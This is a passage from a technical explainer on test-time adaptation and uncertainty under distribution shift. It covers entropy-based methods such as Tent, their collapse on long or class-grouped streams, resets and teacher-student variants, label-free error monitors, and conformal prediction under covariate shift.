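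where $a>0$ is the alignment and $\zeta\ge0$ is the bias. With no bias, a small step that lowers the proxy loss also lowers the true loss, and it lowers it faster if $a$ is larger. If labels were available, the true loss could serve as its own proxy, with $a=1$ and $\zeta=0$. A positive bias allows the gradients to disagree when the true gradient is small, as it is near the best weights.

Entropy can fail this condition. In the earlier one-feature classifier with noisy inputs, lowering the logarithmic loss requires a smaller normalisation weight $\gamma$, but minimising entropy increases $\gamma$.

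Zhou and colleagues measure success against $\theta^*$, the weights that minimise the proxy loss near the starting point. The excess risk at step $t$ is $\ell(\theta_t)-\ell(\theta^*)$. The recovery complexity is the number of steps after which the probability of an excess risk above a target $\epsilon$ stays at or below $\delta$. For an unbiased proxy, they prove that any method that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs, in the worst case, at least about

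$$\frac{C}{B\,a^2\,\epsilon}$$

steps, up to a constant factor. Here $B$ is the batch size, and $C$ measures the correlation between successive inputs and equals 1 if they are independent. Halving the alignment $a$ therefore quadruples the number of steps. Halving $B$ doubles it, but the model sees the same total number of inputs, because each batch is half as large.

Correlated inputs carry less information than independent ones. If the dependence between inputs $i$ places apart is at most $\varrho^i$, then

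$$C=1+\frac{4\sqrt\varrho}{1-\sqrt\varrho}.$$

At $\varrho=0.25$, $C$ is 5, so under the theory a batch of 64 pictures counts as about 13 independent ones. At $\varrho=0.81$, which might occur with neighbouring video frames, the same batch counts as fewer than two.

Zhou and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with one weight, whose best value jumps from 0 to 3.

| Alignment $a$ | Batch size $B$ | Average steps to recovery |
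|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 322 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 82 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 324 |

They also prove an upper bound for ordinary gradient descent with one step per batch. It matches the lower bound except for a factor of $\log((\Delta+\epsilon)/\epsilon)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the shift. This factor is only 4.6 when $\Delta$ is $100\epsilon$. So no algorithm can be much faster in the worst case unless it gets better information than noisy proxy gradients. The match holds for a fixed $\delta$, because the upper bound also grows at least in proportion to $1/\delta$.

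All these results require the updates to stay close to the original weights, in a region where the proxy loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point and the true loss has no flat stretches above its minimum. A deep network may not have such a region around its weights.

Recovery time determines how much change a model can handle. Suppose a stream of 10,000 batches has 20 sudden shifts and is otherwise stable. If the model needs 19 steps to adjust at the start and after every shift, it spends about 4% of the stream recovering. If it needs 322 steps, it spends about 68%.

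### What a biased proxy costs

Success is measured against the proxy's optimum, so a model can recover fully by this definition while its true loss gets worse. Suppose the true loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ and the proxy's gradient is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)+0.3$. The proxy loss is lowest at $\theta=2.4$, where the true loss is 0.18. A model that starts at $\theta=2.8$ has a true loss of 0.02, so adapting it multiplies its true loss by nine while its excess risk on the proxy goes to zero.

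Zhou and colleagues describe the bias as creating an error floor, a level below which no method can reliably bring the excess risk. However, their lower bound does not establish such a floor. Its general form is proportional to

$$\frac{C}{B\,a\,\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2a\epsilon}+\sqrt\zeta\big)^2},$$

which gets smaller as $\zeta$ grows. For $a=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, raising $\zeta$ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the bound almost fourfold. With a positive bias, the bound also stays finite as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so it does not rule out recovery to any target.

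The floor comes from a condition in the upper bound,

$$\frac{\zeta}{a\mu}\le\frac{\epsilon\delta}{2},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the losses curve. With $a=0.5$, $\mu=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the theorem guarantees recovery only for targets of 0.04 or more. Below that, the guarantee for this algorithm lapses, but this doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Under the same assumptions, gradient steps of steadily shrinking size would bring the weights as close to $\theta^*$ as desired, whatever the bias, because the proxy loss has no other minimum nearby. The lasting cost of bias is that $\theta^*$ is not the best choice of weights. Zhou and colleagues show that its true loss can exceed the local minimum by up to $\zeta/(2a\mu)$, and more unlabelled data cannot remove this gap.

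### Tent on shuffled and sorted pictures

Zhou and colleagues then measured the alignment between Tent's entropy gradient and the true gradient, using labels unavailable to Tent. Tent raised accuracy on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and the average alignment was positive on each. The size of the alignment did not predict which benchmark would gain most. CIFAR-10-C had the lowest alignment (0.07) but the largest gain (23 points), while CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.71 and gained 14 points.

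On ImageNet-C, they also changed the order of the pictures so that those of the same class tended to arrive together.

| Order of the pictures | Average alignment | Change in accuracy, points | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Slightly grouped by class | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| More strongly grouped | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Very strongly grouped | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

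In the theory, correlation only slows recovery, by raising $C$. In the last row, however, it made the entropy gradient point, on average, against the true gradient. The theory does not predict this reversal because it assumes positive alignment. Part of the loss may also come from Tent's re-estimated normalisation statistics, which become misleading when a batch contains mostly one class.

### Why entropy can push every input into one class

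For a classifier with scores $g_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the derivative of the entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial g_i}=-p_i\,(\log p_i+H).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises the score of every class with $\log p_i>-H$ and lowers the others. Since $-H$ is the average of $\log p_i$ under the model's own probabilities, the update reinforces the classes that already have high probability. The weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are shared by all inputs, so a step that raises the probability of "cat" for one picture can also raise it for a picture of a dog.

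Suppose eight of every ten pictures show cats and two show dogs. One feature has a normalised value $\bar z$ of 0.5 for cats and $-0.5$ for dogs, and its normalisation statistics stay fixed. The log-odds of "cat" are $\gamma\bar z+\beta$, with $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$ at the start, so the model classifies every picture correctly. The table shows what happens as the model repeatedly updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with entropy steps of size 1.

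| Steps | Probability of "cat" for cats | Probability of "cat" for dogs | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 | 100% |
| 12 | 96% | 51% | 0.28 | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 66% | 0.20 | 80% |

The more numerous cat pictures push $\beta$ up faster than the growing $\gamma$ can separate the two groups. Once the dog pictures cross the boundary, their gradients push their predictions further toward "cat". If half of the later pictures show dogs, accuracy will be 50%. As every probability of "cat" approaches 100%, the entropy and its gradient approach zero, so further entropy steps won't correct the dog predictions.

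Entropy is zero both for a collapsed classifier and for a perfect one that is certain of its answers, so the proxy loss alone cannot distinguish them. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case. DeYO, an entropy method that filters its inputs, was run five times on heavily zoom-blurred pictures, with only the random seed changed. The final entropies were almost identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate.

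The five runs also ended at different weights, which suggests that the proxy loss doesn't have a single lowest point. Shamsi and colleagues propose adapting several copies of the normalisation weights, pushing them apart during the updates and averaging their predictions. They report gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over earlier methods. Averaging reduces the effect of one unlucky run, but every copy still uses entropy as its training signal.

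### Filtering inputs, restoring weights and starting again

Several methods try to prevent collapse by choosing which inputs to learn from. Besides its entropy threshold of 40% of the maximum, EATA has a second filter that ignores pictures whose predictions resemble the average of earlier predictions. This filter would exclude many of the cats in the example above and so reduce their influence on $\beta$. EATA also penalises moving the weights away from their original values.

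CoTTA uses two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies its targets. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which smooths out sudden mistakes. At every step, CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested whether such methods keep working over time. They count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. A common test joins the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity into one stream. Press and colleagues built a stream ten times as long, with 7.5 million pictures per run. Each picture has two corruptions, and along the stream one gets stronger as the other gets weaker. They chose the strengths to keep the unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant.

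Their own method, RDumb, minimises entropy with EATA's two filters but without its penalty, and resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on the shorter stream and on the medium-difficulty version of the longer one.

| Method | Shorter stream | Longer stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
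| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

EATA without its penalty seemed to work well on the shorter stream but collapsed on the longer one. Adding resets to the same filtered loss raised accuracy on the longer stream from 1.1% to 38.9%. Re-estimating the statistics gave a smaller gain but did not collapse, because errors in one batch's statistics do not carry over to the next. When Press and colleagues used a vision transformer, EATA also did worse than the unadapted model (38.5% accuracy compared with 42.0%), while RDumb reached 50.2%.

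Later work suggests that resets may not be enough. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) introduced PeTTA, which adjusts how fast the teacher changes and uses the original model to limit drift. The paper reports that PeTTA beat RDumb on four benchmarks at every reset frequency tried, even when the resets coincided exactly with the shifts. In that comparison, RDumb reset RoTTA instead of the entropy method that Press and colleagues had used.

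*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on five long streams. Four each repeat a standard benchmark 20 times, and the fifth is the long stream from Press and colleagues. The paper also tests versions in which the teacher stays frozen at its original weights while the student keeps learning, including a version of AdaContrast, another teacher-student method. The table shows average accuracy over the five streams.

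| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Tent | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| PeTTA | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| EATA | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| RDumb | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 50.4% | 48.8% |

Three years after its publication, RDumb still had the best average with large batches, but several methods did slightly better with small ones. PeTTA beat RDumb on four of the five streams with small batches, but only on CIFAR-10-C with large ones. PeTTA also collapsed on the stream from Press and colleagues at both batch sizes. Resets therefore remain a strong baseline, though not always the best choice.

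An averaged teacher mostly delays collapse rather than preventing it. If each step sets the teacher to 99.9% its old weights and 0.1% the student's, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the teacher's targets reproduce the student's errors. Across four methods, five streams and two batch sizes, accuracy with an averaged teacher was at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 tests, compared with three with a frozen teacher.

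Freezing the teacher can also prevent useful learning. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream with large batches, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Ordinary CoTTA was the best method on that stream, ahead of RDumb at 41.7%, but its accuracy fell to 8.3% on the stream from Press and colleagues. A version of CoTTA with a slowly changing teacher was ahead of the frozen-teacher version after 20 repetitions of the repeated stream, but fell well below it when Sójka and colleagues extended the stream to 100.

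Resets have a drawback too, because the model has to adapt again after each one. With a reset every 1,000 steps, a model that recovers in 19 steps spends about 2% of its time recovering, and one that needs 322 steps spends about a third. A model that recovers slowly should be reset less often, but errors then have longer to build up. Developers have to choose the interval before they know how quickly conditions will change.

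Adaptation also creates a security risk, because an attacker who controls part of a batch can change the predictions for other people's inputs by influencing the shared statistics or weights. A static predictor does not have this weakness. Filters, limits on update size and resets can reduce or shorten the damage, but a hostile input that looks ordinary may pass a filter, and a reset does not correct predictions already made.

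### Monitoring without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, propose an alarm for models that have become too inaccurate to keep using. It goes off when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error rate on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so developers can check it after every batch. If each bound has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

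When labels are unavailable, the monitor flags predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose it flags 30% of predictions in use, and that correct but flagged predictions made up 5% of all predictions on labelled source data. The monitor then estimates that the error rate is at least about $30-5=25\%$. If the source error was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, this estimate exceeds the 15% limit and the alarm goes off, as long as there is enough data to keep the statistical margins small.

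This estimate is a valid lower bound only if, on average over time,

$$\text{false flags in use}\ \le\ \text{false flags on source data}+\text{missed errors in use}.$$

False flags are correct predictions with low confidence, and missed errors are wrong predictions with high confidence. If a dim room lowers the model's confidence without causing mistakes, the condition can fail and the monitor may then raise a false alarm. Checking the condition during deployment requires labels. Confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but it does not have to be calibrated.

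The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a model that is confidently wrong can escape detection, as Qwen2-VL might on the darkest food photographs. The monitor partly guards against this by resetting its confidence threshold on the labelled source data each time the model is updated. A model that has collapsed to one class will also misclassify most of the source examples, so the new threshold should flag nearly everything and trigger the alarm. This helps less when the model still works on source data and fails only in the new environment.

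Detection can also be slow because the monitor averages over all inputs since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 60%, the average takes about 1,100 more inputs to pass 15%, even without allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor reliably detected excessive error, without false alarms, across a range of datasets, shifts and adaptation methods. The formal guarantee holds for any kind of shift and any loss with a known upper limit, but assumes that successive inputs are independent. Video frames and pictures grouped by class violate this assumption, and strong grouping by class also made Tent collapse.

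## Uncertainty estimates that adjust to the inputs

When a monitor shows that a model has become too inaccurate, users can stop relying on it or accept less specific answers from it, such as "cat or dog" instead of "cat". Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces such sets of answers and guarantees how often they contain the correct answer.

### Split conformal prediction

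The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled examples held out from training. Each held-out example gets a score that is higher the worse the model fits its true label. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability of the true label. Suppose nine held-out pictures have the scores

$$0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.12,\ 0.20,\ 0.31,\ 0.45,\ 0.62,\ 0.90,$$

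and the sets should contain the true label 80% of the time. With $n$ held-out examples and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here that is the eighth score, 0.62. The set for a new picture contains every label whose score is at most 0.62, which means every label with a probability of at least 38%. If the model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 40% and "fox" 10%, the set is "cat" and "dog".

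The guarantee requires the ten examples (nine held-out and one new) to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the new picture's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and the set contains the true label in exactly those cases. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate or overconfident, but a worse model usually needs larger sets.

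The 80% coverage, meaning the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, is an average over pictures. It could be 90% for clear pictures and 50% for grainy ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite proofs that a method guaranteeing coverage at every input, for every distribution, would need intervals of infinite expected length.

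### How noise breaks the guarantee

Clean held-out examples and a noisy new one are not exchangeable. In the earlier regression, the static predictor uses the reading as its prediction, and its error on clean inputs has variance 0.1. If that error is normal, split conformal prediction with many clean held-out examples gives a 90% interval of the reading plus or minus 0.52. Sensor noise of variance 1 raises the error variance to 1.1, and an interval of the same width contains the outcome only 38% of the time.

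Image classifiers fail in the same way. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) reports results on ImageNet-C for prediction sets meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. Without any correction, they contained it 78.7% of the time on average at the lowest corruption severity and 29.8% at the highest. The average set grew only from 2.7 to 3.3 labels out of 1,000, so users could hardly tell from its size that the sets had become less reliable.

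### Weighting the held-out scores

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each held-out score by the likelihood ratio $w$ of its input. For a new input $x$, held-out example $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the smallest score for which the examples scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The weight not assigned to the examples belongs to the new input, whose unknown score counts as infinite.

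Suppose the three highest scores in the example came from dim pictures, which make up a third of the source and two thirds of the target. Dim pictures then have a ratio of 2 and bright ones a ratio of 1/2. For a new dim picture, the denominator is $6\times\tfrac12+3\times2+2=11$. The examples with scores up to 0.62 have 7/11 of the weight, or 64%. Including the last example raises this to 82%, which is above the required 80%, so the threshold rises to 0.90 and the set now includes "fox". If 80% of target pictures were dim, all nine examples together would have less than 80% of the weight. The set would then have to contain every label, because three dim examples are too few to reach the required weight.

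With the true ratio, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the sound from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they estimated the weights from unlabelled inputs, using a classifier that separates source from target.

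Weighting leaves fewer useful examples, so coverage varies more from one held-out sample to the next. A common formula for the effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which gives 6 for the nine pictures above. Worst-case guarantees can be much looser than this suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the held-out set were about 21 times smaller, even though that region must contain well under 1% of the source.

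### Estimated ratios and changed label probabilities

Even weighting by the exact likelihood ratio does not help if noise has changed the label probabilities. In the regression, the size of the error on clean data does not depend on the reading, so any weighting of the clean examples gives the same interval of plus or minus 0.52, and coverage stays at 38%.

On images, the ratio is also hard to estimate, especially when source and target differ greatly. Correia and Louizos instead propose choosing the weights using 300 labelled source pictures and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. The true labels of the corrupted pictures are unknown, but the model can score every possible label, so each picture's true score must lie between the lowest and highest of that picture's scores. They use these limits to derive an upper bound on the coverage error, averaged over all target levels, and choose the weights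 that minimise this bound.

A second version uses tighter limits. It computes the lower limit from labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, as if these were correct, and the upper limit from labels drawn at random. The true scores usually lie between the two, but this is not guaranteed. The table compares this version with other methods, including entropy scaling, an earlier method from Kasa and colleagues that enlarges the sets when the model's predictions on the target are uncertain.

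| Method | Coverage (labels per set), severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Entropy scaling | 96.6% (42.4) | 93.7% (119.3) | 86.1% (282.0) |
| Correia and Louizos, second version | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) |
| Calibration on labelled corrupted pictures | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) |

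Entropy scaling does about as well here as Correia and Louizos's new method. But when they also changed the mix of classes, coverage at severity 5 fell to 31.2% with entropy scaling, compared with 84.5% with their method. Under mild corruption, their method returns more labels than it needs to, 29 when 11 would be enough. They advise checking for a shift before using it, because it can make coverage worse on unshifted data.

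Developers can avoid adaptation by choosing a threshold large enough for the worst environment they know. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on 100 mixtures of 26 image domains. The worst-case threshold reached the target coverage on every mixture but covered far more than necessary. The paper's adaptive methods also reached the target every time, while ordinary split conformal prediction missed it on some mixtures.

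### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

If true labels arrive after the predictions, the sets can respond to actual mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives a larger set. With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step of $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss.

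The level cannot drift far. Below 0 the set contains every label, so a miss is impossible, and above 1 the set is empty, so a miss is certain. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since the total change in the level is $\gamma\sum_t(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$, it follows that

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

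If the level starts at 0.1, the bound in the example is $91/T$, so the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one where the label probabilities change.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how strongly stock prices fluctuate. They compared it with a fixed level of 0.1, recalibrating both methods on the last 1,250 trading days. With the fixed level, coverage was poor for long periods, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two years, stayed as close to 90% as chance allows. Their main comparison shows four of the 12 stocks, selected because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all 12.

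The method needs the true labels, which a phone's camera app rarely gets and a hospital may get only months later. The step size is also a compromise, because a small step reacts slowly to a shift and a large one makes the prediction sets fluctuate.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over time. A method that returned every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage in the long run and be useless. Something similar can happen in the noisy regression if the held-out set stays fixed at 1,000 clean examples. Their largest error is about 1.1, and an interval of plus or minus 1.1 contains only about 70% of the noisy outcomes. To bring the miss rate down to 10%, the method must return the whole number line at least about two thirds of the time.

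Adding recent noisy outcomes to the held-out set would avoid this, and Gibbs and Candès recommend re-estimating the scores regularly. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recomputes past predictions whenever new data arrive, so that old errors also reflect the latest data. In its tests, coverage stayed close to the target, and intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

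Strict control of the average also has a drawback when nothing shifts. An ideal method with a 10% miss rate would make 100,000 misses in a million independent predictions, give or take about 300. The bound above allows a difference of only 91 from 100,000. Adaptive conformal inference can stay within that bound only by making sets too small after unusually few misses and too large after unusually many.

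Gui, Barber and Ma prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) that such a cost is unavoidable if the permitted difference grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. With a looser limit, a method can match the rate at which ordinary split conformal prediction approaches the right coverage on independent data. Their method uses ordinary prediction sets and switches to sets containing every label or none only when the next outcome could exceed the limit. In simulations of 250,000 steps, it kept coverage at each step closer to 90% than adaptive conformal inference with shrinking step sizes did under the same limit. Keeping the sets informative while the distribution drifts remains an open problem.

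### A prior that depends on the new input

A Bayesian model can become less certain before any label arrives. It starts from a prior distribution over its weights $\theta$, updates this to a posterior using the training data, and averages its predictions over the posterior. Ordinarily, a new unlabelled input $x^*$ does not change the posterior. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on $x^*$ through an energy function. For two classes it is

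$$E(\theta)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big],$$

and the prior is proportional to $e^{E(\theta)}$.

If the weights give the new input $x^*$ a probability $p$ of class 1, that input multiplies their prior by $p(1-p)$. The factor is 0.25 at $p=50\%$ but only about 0.01 at $p=99\%$, so the prior favours weights that are uncertain about the new input. The factor has the same effect as adding two imaginary examples at $x^*$, one from each class.

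Slavutsky and Blei illustrate this with a logistic regression on two features, with log-odds $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. In training, the second feature is always 1/2, so the data can determine $\beta_1$ and the sum $\beta_0+\beta_2/2$, but not $\beta_2$. Suppose that for some value of $x_1$ the log-odds are 2 when $x_2=1/2$, and that $\beta_2$ could equally well be $-2$, 0 or 2. A new input with the same $x_1$ but $x_2=5/2$ has log-odds $2+2\beta_2$, which could be $-2$, 2 or 6.

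| $\beta_2$ | Probability of class 1 | Factor $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 12% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

With equal weights on the three values, an ordinary Bayesian model gives class 1 a probability of 67%. The new prior nearly rules out $\beta_2=2$ and lowers the probability to 51%. If the second feature were still 1/2, all three values would give 88%, and the new input would not change their relative weights.

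The factor peaks at 50% for familiar inputs too, so at full strength the prior would make a flexible model underconfident on its training data. Slavutsky and Blei limit this effect in their experiments by giving the prior term a weight of at most 0.01. The extra uncertainty can also be wrong. If $\beta_2$ is really 0, the right probability for the new input is 88% rather than 51%.

The model is trained on many small random samples of the training data to prepare it for shifts, since some samples differ from the whole by chance. But resampling cannot create new values, so every sample in the two-feature example would still have $x_2=1/2$.

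In a synthetic test with the middle of the input range removed from the training data, the method had a calibration error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 9.9 for three earlier methods. It was also the most accurate of the four on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The reported results on real data cover only accuracy and prediction error, so whether its confidence is better calibrated on real images is untested. Once trained, the method uses only the new input and the fixed training data, so it is a static predictor whose uncertainty depends on the input.

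### Honest uncertainty and restored accuracy

Correia and Louizos got the right coverage at severity 5 by calibrating on labelled corrupted pictures, but the average set contained 339 of the 1,000 labels, too many to be of much use in identifying what a picture shows. The sets are so large because the model, trained on clean pictures, is less accurate on corrupted ones. Changing the threshold makes the sets large enough to reflect this lower accuracy, but it doesn't change how the model ranks the labels.

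The noisy regression shows how much a better predictor could narrow such answers:

| Predictor and calibration data | 90% interval | Coverage on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unchanged, clean data | ±0.52 | 38% |
| Reading unchanged, noisy data | ±1.73 | 90% |
| Half the reading, noisy data | ±1.27 | 90% |

Recalibration alone makes the interval more than three times as wide. Halving the reading then narrows it by about a quarter. No narrower interval can cover 90% of outcomes at every reading, so the remaining increase over ±0.52 comes from information the noise destroyed.
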